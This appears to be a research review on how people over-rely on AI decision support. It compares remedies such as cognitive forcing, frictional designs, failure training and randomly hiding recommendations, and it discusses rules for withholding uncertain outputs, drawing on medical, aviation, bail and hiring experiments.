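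Each participant judged 12 houses, and the software was wrong about half of them.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the software when it was wrong | Disagreed with it when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended price and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, without the price | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for all three prices, without a recommendation | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the recommended price reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 20 points, but people who saw only one unlabelled set of evidence also missed many right predictions. They often ignored the evidence, apparently because they could not tell which price it supported. Showing evidence for all three prices prevented most of these misses and took no extra time. It also slightly improved the Brier score, which penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones, from 0.29 to 0.27 (lower is better).

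Some of the agreement in the lower two rows is coincidence, since those participants never saw the prediction. As with cognitive forcing, the trade-off depends on how often the software errs. The software would have to err in more than about a quarter of cases for evidence for all three prices to produce more right answers than a recommendation, even if everyone who stopped agreeing with a wrong prediction had found the right price instead.

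Evidence can mislead people just as a recommendation can. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, although the correct price was high. In a follow-up experiment, everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium. If the dosing software used the outdated creatinine value, all of its evidence would support the wrong interval.

### Deliberate friction in medical software

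Programmed inefficiencies are features that deliberately make it harder, or less natural, for a doctor to rely on the software. One prototype from 2019 has doctors enter several inputs and displays qualitative pictures instead of exact figures, which might mislead them. Dosing software built this way might show a shaded range instead of "1,000 mg". The proposal is a design approach and includes no measurements of its effect on doctors' decisions.

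Later experiments tested related designs, often called frictional, on doctors. In one, 16 orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures on 18 X-rays. Each doctor made a diagnosis alone and then saw three similar past X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's answer and one that did not. The software offered no diagnosis of its own. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 decisions, correcting 11 errors and making five new ones. Total errors fell from 61 to 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

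Another design encouraged doubt about the software. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors saw the AI's diagnosis first, then two similar X-rays, one the AI had previously diagnosed correctly and one it had misdiagnosed. Doctors changed about 4% of their decisions, more often for the worse. The more experienced doctors made a disproportionate share of these harmful changes, yet rated the design more useful than the less experienced doctors did.

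Doctors may accept friction more readily than the public if it resembles the way they already work. Eleven Swiss radiologists tried two mock-ups for reading MRI scans. One suggested a single diagnosis, and the other offered three or four with evidence for each. The radiologists thought the second would fit much better into their work and did not think it took noticeably more effort. Some felt comparing several diagnoses encouraged reflection and was worth an extra minute. But the researchers did not assess whether it made the radiologists' diagnoses more accurate.

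### Training with failures

An organisation can also leave the screen as it is and train its users. In training with failures, staff practise on a system that sometimes gives wrong advice and learn afterwards which advice was wrong, so they know what the system's errors look like before a patient is at risk.

In the flight simulation, people caught far more of the software's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. Both groups faced many failures, so exposure alone was not enough to make people catch them. Training might work better if the practice system's reliability also changed during the session.

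Parasuraman and Manzey's review found the evidence on training in general discouraging. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved doctors' diagnoses more than teaching them about reasoning errors beforehand.

Training takes staff away from their work but does not slow their later decisions. It could cause under-reliance if the practice system errs far more often than the real one and staff remain suspicious when they return to the ward. Its effect may also wear off, and the organisation would then have to repeat the training or seed occasional errors into daily work.

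### How the remedies compare

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a remedy preserves skill over months of use.

| Remedy | Effect | Burden | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Mixed; can increase acceptance of right and wrong advice alike | Time to read and check them | Many experiments with conflicting results |
| Confidence values | Better accuracy in one experiment, no added benefit in another | Very small | Weak; small groups of participants |
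| Cognitive forcing | Wrong advice followed in 48% of cases instead of 64%; no gain in overall accuracy | Up to 30 seconds per case; more complex to use | Moderate; a randomised experiment with laypeople in one session |
| Commit-then-reveal | Overall scores similar to seeing the AI first, but lower on diagnosis and next steps | About one to one and a half minutes per case | Moderate for overall scores, weak for wrong advice; a randomised trial with doctors |
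| Partial explanations | Less acceptance of wrong advice than with no explanation, more than with a full one | Users must complete the reasoning | Moderate; two online experiments |
| Evidence for every option, no recommendation | Agreement with wrong predictions down from 74% to 53%; disagreement with right ones up from 18% to 24% | No extra time | Moderate; one online experiment with laypeople |
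| Frictional designs for doctors | Few changed decisions, no clear gain in accuracy | A second look at each case | Weak; 11 to 16 doctors per experiment |
| Training with failures | Uncertain | Time away from work, probably repeated | Weak; mostly indirect |

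## How does randomised display work, and does it keep people alert?

In randomised display, experts decide some cases, chosen at random, without seeing the system's output. The hope is that they will also check the output more carefully when they do see it. Flight-simulation experiments from the 1990s support part of this idea. After ten minutes doing an automated task by hand, people caught more of the software's failures, although the benefit faded. No published trial appears to have tested whether hiding AI advice at random keeps experts alert over months of work.

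Randomised display can prevent many errors only if it makes experts more likely to catch the wrong recommendations they still see. Suppose software generates 1,000 dose recommendations for a doctor, 50 of them wrong, and hides one in ten at random. It would hide about 5 of the wrong recommendations, and she would still see the other 45.

### Five design choices

| Choice | Options | Setting in the dosing example |
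|---|---|---|
| What to hide | All outputs, the recommendation only, or a single parameter such as the confidence value | Dose, interval, risk score, confidence value and explanation |
| Unit of the draw | A case, a session, a room or a day | One course of antibiotics |
| Probability of hiding | Any value between 0 and 1 | 10% |
| Warning | In advance, when the expert reaches the decision, or none | Doctors know the policy but learn about each order only at the dosing screen |
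| Reveal | Never, or after the expert has recorded a decision | After the doctor has entered her dose |

Hiding everything gives the doctor the most practice and shows what she can do alone. If the software hides only the dose and interval, the other items still give her clues. "Creatinine normal" could steer her towards 12 hours almost as surely as the recommendation itself. Hiding only the confidence value gives her no practice at choosing a dose, but it lets the hospital test whether that value changes what doctors accept. The software can also decide at random whether to hide each item separately. If it independently hides the confidence value in 10% of orders and the explanation in 10%, doctors see both items in 81% of orders, only one in 18% and neither in 1%.

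Hiding alerts is riskier than hiding recommendations. A doctor notices when a recommended dose is missing because she has to fill in the box herself, but a prescription whose warning has been hidden looks the same as a safe one. Silently hiding alerts would therefore invite errors of omission. The hospital in the example leaves its allergy and interaction alerts on.

What each random draw covers affects how independent the doctor's decision is. If the software made a new draw every day for the same patient, she might see "every 12 hours" on Monday and repeat it on Tuesday, when the recommendation is hidden. Making one draw for each course of treatment avoids this. Drawing by session, room or day is easier to arrange and gives her longer stretches of practice, but she then knows for hours at a time whether she has the software's help. The colonoscopy clinics in Poland and Japan switched AI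 on and off by day or by room.

Doctors should know that the hospital hides some recommendations, or they may mistake a blank screen for a fault. Another concern is how they react when the help disappears. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people gave up on fewer problems than the comparison group while they had an AI assistant, but on more after it was removed. No one was warned of the removal, so it is unclear whether a warning would have helped.

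In hidden cases, the software's output can be shown after the doctor records her own answer, an approach called commit-then-reveal. The patient still benefits from the software, and the doctor learns at once where she and the software disagree, but she may enter a careless first answer just to see the recommendation. Never showing the output removes that temptation, but then the software can't catch her mistakes.

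### The procedure, step by step

1. Before the start, the hospital lists the cases in which the software always displays its output. For antibiotics, these might be newborns, patients in septic shock and any order that the doctor marks as urgent when she opens it.
2. A doctor opens a new antibiotic order. The software calculates its recommendation as usual and stores it with the values it used and its own version number.
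3. The software checks the order against the list. If the order is on it, the software displays everything and logs the order as excluded.
4. For every other order, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and hides its output if the number is below 0.1. It stores the result, so that closing and reopening the order does not produce a new draw.
5. The doctor reads the record and then moves to the dosing screen. There she finds either the five displayed parameters or a notice that she has to choose the dose herself.
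6. She enters a dose and an interval. If she needs the recommendation, she can press a button to display it and give a reason.
7. On a hidden order, the software now reveals its recommendation, and she confirms or changes her own.
8. The software logs the draw, what the screen displayed, which results she opened, her first and final decisions, the time she took and any use of the button.
9. A pharmacist later works out the right dose for the hidden orders and for a random sample of the others, without knowing which are which.

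The creatinine of the man with pneumonia has doubled since the measurement the software used. His order is not on the list, and the software draws the random number 0.04, so it hides its output. The doctor needs to know how well his kidneys work to choose a dosing interval, so she opens this morning's result and writes "every 24 hours". The software then displays "every 12 hours". Because she has just seen the new value, she can tell why the two intervals differ. She keeps her own and reports the fault. If the software had drawn 0.62, she would have seen "every 12 hours" first and might never have opened the result.

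The software has to apply the exclusions before the draw. If doctors could exempt a patient after seeing that the recommendation was missing, they would probably exempt the hardest cases, leaving the hidden orders easier than the shown ones. Orders in which the doctor pressed the button stay in the hidden group for the same reason. If the list covers 50 of 1,000 orders, the software hides its output in about 95 of the other 950.

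### What chance adds to a schedule

A hospital could instead hide every tenth recommendation, or switch the software off on Fridays. A fixed schedule is simpler, and the hospital could have an extra pharmacist on duty at the right time. But a doctor who has just written an order unaided knows that the next nine will come with a recommended dose, and under the Friday schedule she can put off a difficult order until Saturday. With a separate random draw for each order, the chance of a hidden recommendation is always 10%, regardless of earlier orders, so she cannot save her effort for orders she knows will come without one.

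This advantage depends on when she learns the result of the draw. If the recommendation is already on the screen when she opens the record, she knows that this is not an unaided case and can relax. Uncertainty can make her read the record properly only if she has to read it before she finds out, so the software in the example shows no recommendation until the dosing screen. Even then, a hurried doctor could click straight through to see whether a dose is there.

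Randomisation also makes orders with the AI's output hidden comparable to those with it shown. Patients who start treatment on a Friday may be sicker than those who start on a Tuesday, and a different team may treat them. A random draw is unrelated to how ill the patient is, who is on duty or anything else about the case, including things nobody records. With enough orders, the two groups differ on average only in what the screen displayed, so a difference in the doctors' decisions is evidence of the display's effect.

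Hiding orders at random gives doctors uneven amounts of practice. A doctor who writes 60 eligible orders a day will have about six hidden ones, and her chance of having none that day is about one in 500. A colleague who writes five a week will have none in about 59% of weeks, although he probably needs the practice more. The hospital could reduce this unevenness by hiding exactly three of every 30 orders, in random order, for each doctor. However, a doctor who keeps count could then sometimes predict whether the last few orders in a set will be hidden.

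### Adaptive automation

The idea of taking help away for a while is much older than current AI. Adaptive automation can switch itself on or off, or change how much it does, while a person is working. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers edited for the US Navy, presents it as a way to keep a fighter pilot's workload at the right level. The software takes over tasks when the pilot has too much to do and can hand them back when the pilot has less to do. Researchers hoped this would also keep pilots involved and preserve their manual skills, which ordinary automation seemed to erode.

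The papers describe four ways to trigger a switch between automated and manual work. The software can react to an event such as the appearance of a hostile aircraft, to a drop in the pilot's measured performance, to bodily signs of strain, or to a model that predicts when performance will fall. None of these triggers is random, because the designers wanted help to arrive and leave at the best moment. Randomised display also returns people to manual work, but a random draw decides when.

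### Ten minutes of manual control

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short spell of manual work makes people better at supervising software. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did the same three jobs as in the flight simulation that compared constant and varying reliability, and again had to catch the engine faults that the software missed.

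One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then handed them back to the software. In another group, only those who had caught too few faults by then did this. A comparison group left the gauges to the software throughout.

All the groups caught few of the faults that the software missed in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then spent ten minutes in manual control caught significantly more faults afterwards than the comparison group, even though the software was handling the gauges again.

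Two earlier accounts of what appears to be the same experiment, both in Morrison's collection, include figures. In the first 40 minutes, the 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35% of the faults that the software missed. In the ten minutes after manual control, the two groups that had taken over the gauges caught an average of 60%, compared with roughly 30% in the comparison group. The gap narrowed over the remaining half hour. Even the peak of 60% was below the 75% or more that people in an earlier experiment had caught when they watched the gauges without any software.

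The two ways of choosing who took over worked about equally well, but they can hardly have differed much in practice. People in the second group went back to manual control if they had caught less than 57% of the faults. The average was about 35%, so most of them must have gone back to manual control.

Doubling the detection rate is a large effect for ten minutes of work, but the experiment does not establish why it happened. People practised spotting faults while they monitored the gauges manually, so they may have become better at it. They may also have become more alert because something had changed, as when the software's reliability varied. A group that had taken a break or switched to another task would have helped to separate these explanations. If change alone matters, a hospital might get the same benefit without hiding the AI's advice.

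Experienced pilots responded similarly. Eight pilots caught about 70% of faults by hand but about 55% of those the software missed. In the same comparison, 12 non-pilots fell further, from over 75% to about 32%. In another test, pilots who had a ten-minute manual period caught more faults afterwards than pilots who did not.

Because the benefit faded, the researchers also tried repeating the treatment. In a two-hour experiment, non-pilots took over the gauges twice, half an hour apart. Detection improved after each period and stayed above its starting level overall. The researchers concluded that repeated manual periods could sustain the benefit, and that a higher detection target would require more of them.

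### When to switch, and how often

A manual period may help only if it comes at the right time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn (1999), in *Adaptive Aiding and Adaptive Task Allocation Enhance Human-Machine Interaction*, had 24 pilots fly a simulated hour that was busy for the first 20 minutes, quiet for the next 20 and busy for the last 20, like take-off, cruise and landing. One group took over the engine display for ten minutes in the quiet phase and had help with steering in the busy phases. Another group had the reverse, so their extra manual work came when they were busiest. The rest had neither.

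Pilots who worked manually in the quiet phase caught significantly more of the software's failures than the other two groups, and they were still ahead in the last 20 minutes. Pilots who worked manually in the busy phases did no better than those who never took over. However, the quiet-phase group also had help with steering in the last phase, which left them more attention for the engine display. That help may explain their lasting advantage as much as the earlier practice does.

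A random draw hides recommendations regardless of how busy the doctor is. If the result carries over to hospitals, hiding a recommendation during a busy night shift adds to her workload and does little to keep her alert. The hospital could use a lower probability of hiding at busy times and log the probability that applied to each order. It would then have to compare orders with hidden recommendations to orders with shown ones from equally busy periods.

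Switching can also be too frequent. In one experiment in Morrison's collection, people could hand the steering to the software for two minutes at a time, or the software took it over at times copied from another participant. They switched between three and ten times in 20 minutes. Performance was worse in sessions with more switches, though the difference was slightly smaller when people controlled the switching. This analysis was preliminary, and participants who called for help often may have done so because they were struggling. Randomising the display for every order produces more switches than any of these experiments, but a doctor starts afresh with each patient anyway, so switching may disrupt her less than it would someone who has to take over a moving aircraft.

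The short-cycle experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1991 gives some reassurance about handing work back to people. In it, 24 young adults, mostly students, did steering, gauge monitoring and fuel management by hand for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, software did one of the three jobs for most participants, and then everyone did all three by hand again. They went through this cycle four times over two days.

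People did about 12.5% better on average at the two remaining jobs while the software did the third, but the gain was statistically reliable only in the first cycle. When they took the third job back after ten minutes of automation, they performed about as well as before, although with six people for each automated job, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss. The experiment did not test whether alternating makes people more alert to the software's mistakes, because it measured how well they did the manual jobs. The only check on their supervision was to ask them, after some of the cycles, how many small irregularities they had noticed in the automated job, and they reported about 40% of them.

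### Later research on adaptive automation

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 experiments on adaptive automation published since 2000 and expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual results.

| Outcome | Average benefit of adaptive automation (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the task | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
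| Safety, including catching failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

A value of 0.30 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of people without it. The gain is modest, and the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. Only around half of the studies found that people did their main task faster or more accurately. Johnson mentions an experiment by Sauer and colleagues in which no form of automation had a clear advantage when stress was low, and adds that null results tended to occur where ordinary automation already handled the task well. Hospitals and employers buy decision support because it is usually right, so much of it fits that description.

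The averages are weak evidence about the effect of withholding help, because in many of these experiments the software gave extra help when people were overloaded rather than taking help away, and the comparison was sometimes with fully manual work. Systems that switched in response to a person's poor performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and some operators experienced the switch as a reprimand. Random hiding at least avoids seeming like a reprimand, because it doesn't depend on how well the doctor is performing.

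There is almost no evidence on skill. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, and only two had them do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

### Tests with AI advice

Of the experiments covered so far, only the study of family doctors by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro hid AI advice from experts at random. It had no comparison group of doctors who saw suggestions every time, so the researchers could not tell whether hiding some suggestions made the doctors more critical of the ones they did see.

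Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, came closer to testing what happens when help stops and starts. They had 189 members of the US public play a 16-minute game in which players scored points by intercepting moving objects. An AI assistant suggested where to move next. Some players had it throughout, some never, some only in the first half and some only in the second. Players generally scored higher with the assistant. The researchers found no sign that using it first made people play worse once it was gone, or that it taught them anything lasting. But players whose assistant was removed had used it for only eight minutes, which is a short time in which to lose a skill, and the experiment did not measure whether players noticed bad suggestions.

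INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a much longer study, in which more than 200 chess students took part in a 12-week training programme. Everyone received AI tips at moments the platform chose. A randomly selected group could also ask for help at any time by pressing a button. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* names the underlying paper as *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, by Poulidis and two co-authors.

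Students without the button improved by 64%, and those with it by 30%. The students with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. They also completed 24% fewer training games, so some of the gap reflects less practice overall. Stronger players were no better protected than beginners.

This is good evidence that people who control their own access to help will use more of it than is good for their learning. It counts against letting doctors choose which recommendations to hide, and is a reason to monitor how often they press the button in step 6. It is weaker evidence for random hiding, because the platform gave tips at moments that seemed useful rather than at random, and because chess students are still learning a skill that a senior doctor already has.

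Long gaps between uses of a system do not seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance on recommendations grew with repeated use, even when that use was brief and spread over a longer period. It may matter whether people do the task themselves in between. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants' later unaided ability was more closely related to how much they had reasoned independently than to how often they had asked the AI for help. The people who reasoned for themselves may already have been better at puzzles or keener to learn, so this does not prove that making others reason for themselves would improve their unaided ability.

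Software that sometimes withholds its answer can also improve the decisions people make while using it. Harvard's engineering school reports two online experiments in which 316 and 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. The software learned when to show a full recommendation, only part of an explanation, or no answer. People who used a version trained for accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. But the software tailored what it showed to the person and the case, so the gain can't be credited to withholding alone, still less to withholding at random.

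### What remains inferred

The case for randomised display consists of several claims, and the experiments support only the first one directly.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| After a spell of manual work, people catch more of the software's failures | Tested in flight simulations, with pilots and non-pilots |
| The same applies to judging a recommendation | Inferred |
| Scattered single cases work as well as ten unbroken minutes | Inferred |
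| Unpredictable hiding works better than a known schedule | Inferred |
| The benefit lasts for months | Inferred; repeated manual periods sustained it within a two-hour experiment |
| A small share of unaided cases preserves skill | Inferred; the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics counts against it, if AI caused that fall |

Findings about how people monitor gauges may not hold for how they judge recommendations. In the flight simulations, the software failed to detect an engine fault, so people who missed the fault made errors of omission. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose makes an error of commission, but participants in those experiments never had to reject advice. The results therefore apply most directly to software that flags problems, such as a system that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram.

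The effect of unpredictability on alertness has not been fairly tested either. In the 1999 experiment, clear on-screen signals marked each change, and the 1993 collection describes similar warnings. People improved even though they knew exactly when they were on their own. A known schedule might therefore keep people just as alert. If so, the main reason to randomise would be to make hidden and shown cases comparable.

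A trial could settle most of this by randomising doctors as well as orders. One group would always see the recommendations and the other would have 10% of them hidden. After six months, the researchers would compare the share of visible wrong recommendations that each group caught, then test both groups without the software. They would need about 390 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, each group would have to see about 19,500 recommendations, and more in practice because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. A single hospital would struggle to provide that many, but several hospitals together could.

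### Proposals for regular unaided work

Even without such a trial, Pattern Playground, an online collection of interface designs, recommends that a system occasionally present a task as if no AI were involved, record the user's answer and then reveal the AI's answer. It suggests doing this for every *n*th decision, when the user's engagement seems to decline, or as often as the user prefers. Users could skip the exercise but might have to explain why. The collection advises against the method where mistakes matter little, where the necessary knowledge changes quickly, or where the user could not do the task alone.

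The proposal reports no trial to support its claim that consistent use of this method can maintain skill. Two of its options would also lose the benefits of chance, because a user can count to *n*, and users who set their own frequency may choose the lowest, as the chess students' behaviour suggests. Its most useful point is that the value comes from comparing the user's answer with the software's and explaining the difference. A doctor who wrote "every 24 hours" and then sees "every 12 hours" learns little, and may even give up a correct answer, unless she can also see which creatinine value the software used.

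Other proposals are less specific. Ruitenberg, writing for the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, argues that controllers should keep their manual skills as a fallback even where software could fully take over part of the job. He does not say how often they should practise. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes a checklist against over-reliance and deskilling. The checklist calls for systems that identify high-impact decisions and enforce human participation in them, and for organisations to periodically reassess how much their staff rely on AI. A hospital could enforce participation by hiding the recommendation until the doctor has entered her own dose, but it could also do so by only requiring her signature.

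## When is it better to withhold by rule than at random?

Withholding by rule is better when an organisation wants more accurate decisions straight away and knows when the software's output does harm. Hiding outputs at random is better for giving experts practice on ordinary cases and for measuring what they can do alone.

The usual rule is to hide an output when the software is uncertain. Two lines of research support this rule, one based on decision-makers' fear of blame and the other on mistakes that experts make when they combine the software's evidence with their own.

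### Following advice to avoid blame

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who understands the software's advice perfectly and still follows it too often. Their main example is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. She can make two kinds of error. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble costs c₁, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear costs c₂. If p is the probability of trouble, she should release him when

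p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Now suppose the software recommends detention. If she releases him anyway and he commits a crime, she bears an extra personal cost, Δ. To keep her own expected cost as low as possible, she releases him only when

p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If both errors carry a penalty of 1, and the extra penalty Δ for wrongly releasing someone the software recommended detaining is 2, the risk above which a judge detains falls from 50% to 25%. A judge who puts a man's risk at 35% after weighing everything, including the recommendation, will then detain him, though she would release him without the extra penalty. The full model also allows for an extra penalty when she wrongly detains someone the software recommended releasing.

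Audits and the risk of blame can discourage experts from overruling the software. A doctor accused of causing harm has to show that she followed accepted practice, which is harder if she overruled the software. A manager can more easily excuse a bad hire if the software recommended the candidate. The pressure is often one-sided. For example, a judge is less likely to be blamed for wrongly detaining a defendant than for wrongly releasing one, because nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

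Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can have the same effect without any audit. People judge losses relative to a reference point, which McLaughlin and Spiess assume becomes the recommended action. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the extra loss from wrongly releasing someone is Δ = (λ − 1)c₂.

The larger the extra cost, the more often the judge follows the software and the more of her own knowledge she ignores. If the software is weak and the cost is high enough, she would decide better without a recommendation. Teaching her about the software's accuracy would not help, because in the model she already knows it. The paper is theoretical, but it cites a study by Albright in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risk in bail decisions.

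### Why hiding a score can improve decisions

A score near the middle of the scale carries little information but can still put pressure on the judge. One of the paper's examples can be used to calculate the effect of hiding such scores.

Suppose a defendant's true risk is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. The software calculates one from his record, and the judge forms the other from what she sees in court. The two numbers are independent, and every value is equally likely. The software has no access to the judge's number, so it displays its best estimate of the risk, a score between 25% and 75%. Wrongly releasing or wrongly detaining a defendant counts as a loss of 1, and the judge faces an extra penalty of 2 if she wrongly releases someone with a score above 50%.

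A defendant has a score of 52%, so the software's number is 0.54. He makes a good impression in court, and the judge's number is 0.2. His true risk is 37%, which means she should release him. But she fears blame and releases defendants only if their risk is 25% or less, so she detains him. She detains everyone with a score above 50%, because their risk is always above 25%.

If the software hides all scores between 45% and 55%, she sees no score for this man. She assumes his score is about 50%, estimates his risk at 35% and releases him.

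| | Wrong decisions when the score is 45% to 55% | Wrong decisions in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| No fear of blame, all scores shown | 37.3% | 33.3% |
| No fear of blame, middle scores hidden | 37.5% | 33.4% |
| Fear of blame, all scores shown | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Fear of blame, middle scores hidden | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Hiding the middle scores slightly harms a judge who doesn't fear blame, because she loses information. For a judge who does, hiding the 200 middle scores in 1,000 cases prevents about 10 errors. Hiding 200 scores at random would instead add about four errors, because she would also lose many informative scores. Random hiding could make up for this only if it made her more careful in the 800 cases where she still sees a score.

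The rule can also hide too much. In this example, the fearful judge does best when the software hides the middle 41% of scores, which lowers her error rate to 34.0%. Hiding every score raises it to 37.5%. A court would not know the size of Δ and could easily choose the wrong range. It would also gain little from hiding scores if people blamed the judge just as much for errors she made without one.

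When the software gives only a yes-or-no recommendation, adding a "don't know" answer has a smaller downside. The judge can then receive any of three messages instead of two, so she gains information as well as relief from the pressure.

### Advice for people who sometimes overrule it

Changing a recommendation can work as well as hiding it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) starts from the idea of selective compliance, in which people follow advice when they are unsure and overrule it when they know better. The advice then matters only when people follow it, so designers should choose the advice that works best in those cases.

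They tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants, who were not professional recruiters. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. The participant knew which role each applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

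Most type E applicants were good, but only because of the engineers among them. Software designed to be right as often as possible therefore recommends hiring every type E applicant. But participants already knew that engineers were good and needed help only with the others, most of whom were bad. So another version of the software recommended rejecting type E applicants, since participants were expected to overrule it for engineers.

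| Recommendations | Withheld for | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 69.5% |
| Best guess for all applicants | Nobody | 76.2% |
| Best guess for all applicants, with gaps | Types B and C | 78.8% |
| Best guess for non-engineers | Nobody | 81.6% |
| Best guess for non-engineers, with gaps | Types B and C | 80.1% |

Withholding helped when the software gave its best guess for all applicants. It did not help when the software already aimed its advice at the applicants participants were unsure about, though the difference between 81.6% and 80.1% could be chance. A rational participant would have done best with the version in the last row, making one mistake in 25 decisions, but real participants made about five. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people decided somewhat erratically when they had to choose for themselves, and that complicated rules reduced their performance.

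The winning version would be dangerous in a hospital because it gives advice that is wrong for some people and relies on the user to overrule it. The participants knew for certain that every engineer was good, whereas doctors often accept wrong advice they could have caught. Hiding a recommendation is safer than showing a wrong one and hoping the doctor objects.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

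The best evidence from experts for hiding uncertain outputs comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. With each patient's X-rays, they saw the AI's estimated probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. In parts of the experiment, they read the same patient's X-rays with and without AI, in one version at least two weeks apart. The researchers took the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

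The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The AI did not improve readings on average because its benefits and harms cancelled out. It improved readings when it gave a condition a very low probability, and made them worse when it gave an intermediate one. It also made them worse when the radiologist, working alone, was already confident that nothing was wrong.

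To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence. Leaving out a constant, their result is

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.87 × log(odds without AI)

The strength of the evidence is the probability of the AI's output if the patient has the condition, divided by its probability if the patient doesn't. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is nine times as likely if the patient has it. If the two sources are independent, both should get a weight of 1, and the probability should rise to 69%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to about 35%.

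The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI that reacts to the same shadow adds little, but she may count it as new evidence and become more suspicious. This explains how radiologists who gave the AI too little weight overall could still be misled by it. In 21.5% of the readings, treating the AI as independent would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and those readings did get worse with AI.

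Readings with the AI also took about 4% longer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless training can correct the radiologists' mistakes. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who saw its predictions, but when it was uncertain, radiologists did better without it.

These results seem to conflict with the model of the fearful judge, who gives the software too much weight. But the radiologists were reading old cases, so no patient could sue them for overruling the AI. The results of both studies support hiding uncertain outputs. The case for letting the AI decide alone when it is confident is weaker, because nobody would catch its mistakes and radiologists would get no practice on those cases.

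### Systems that abstain or defer

A system that abstains gives no output when its uncertainty is too high. McLaughlin and Spiess mention software for predicting sepsis that can answer "I don't know". A system that defers hands a case to the expert when the expert is likely to do better.

An abstaining system and a deferring system can treat the same case differently. Suppose dosing software gives its recommended dose a 70% chance of being right. If it abstains whenever that chance is below 80%, it will hide the dose, even if doctors working alone choose the right dose for such patients only 60% of the time. A deferring system would compare the 70% with the 60% and show the recommendation.

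To decide when to withhold advice, a hospital needs to know how well its doctors do without the software on each kind of patient. McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule from such records. In hiring, if accepting a bad applicant is as serious an error as rejecting a good one, the software should recommend rejecting a type of applicant only if more than half of those whom unaided people hired turned out to be bad, and recommend hiring only if more than half of those they rejected turned out to be good. If neither is true, it should make no recommendation, and if both are, it should make the one that corrects more errors. This rule gives the best guaranteed result if people are at least as likely to follow advice when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would be right, and if having the software does not make their own decisions worse.

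Neither abstention nor deferral reliably hides errors that the software cannot detect, such as the dose based on an outdated creatinine value. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the software had low confidence in 150, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. If it hides those 150, the other 20 errors stay on the screen. Hiding 150 recommendations at random removes only seven or eight errors on average, but about three of them are among the 20 that the software was confident about.

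### Choosing the type of help for each person

A rule can also take account of who is making the decision. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the Harvard experiments with 316 and 964 people, in which software varied its help with choosing exercise programmes. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions lead to the highest reward.

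The software chose among four types of help, including an explanation without a recommendation and help only on request. Its choice depended partly on the AI's uncertainty and how much the person enjoyed effortful thinking. According to Harvard SEAS, it also used a running assessment of the person's skill. The software was rewarded either for a correct decision or for a correct answer to later questions that measured what the person had learned.

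The researchers first had 142 people make decisions while the software chose the type of help at random. They used the results to work out which type was best in each situation, then tested the resulting rules on new participants.

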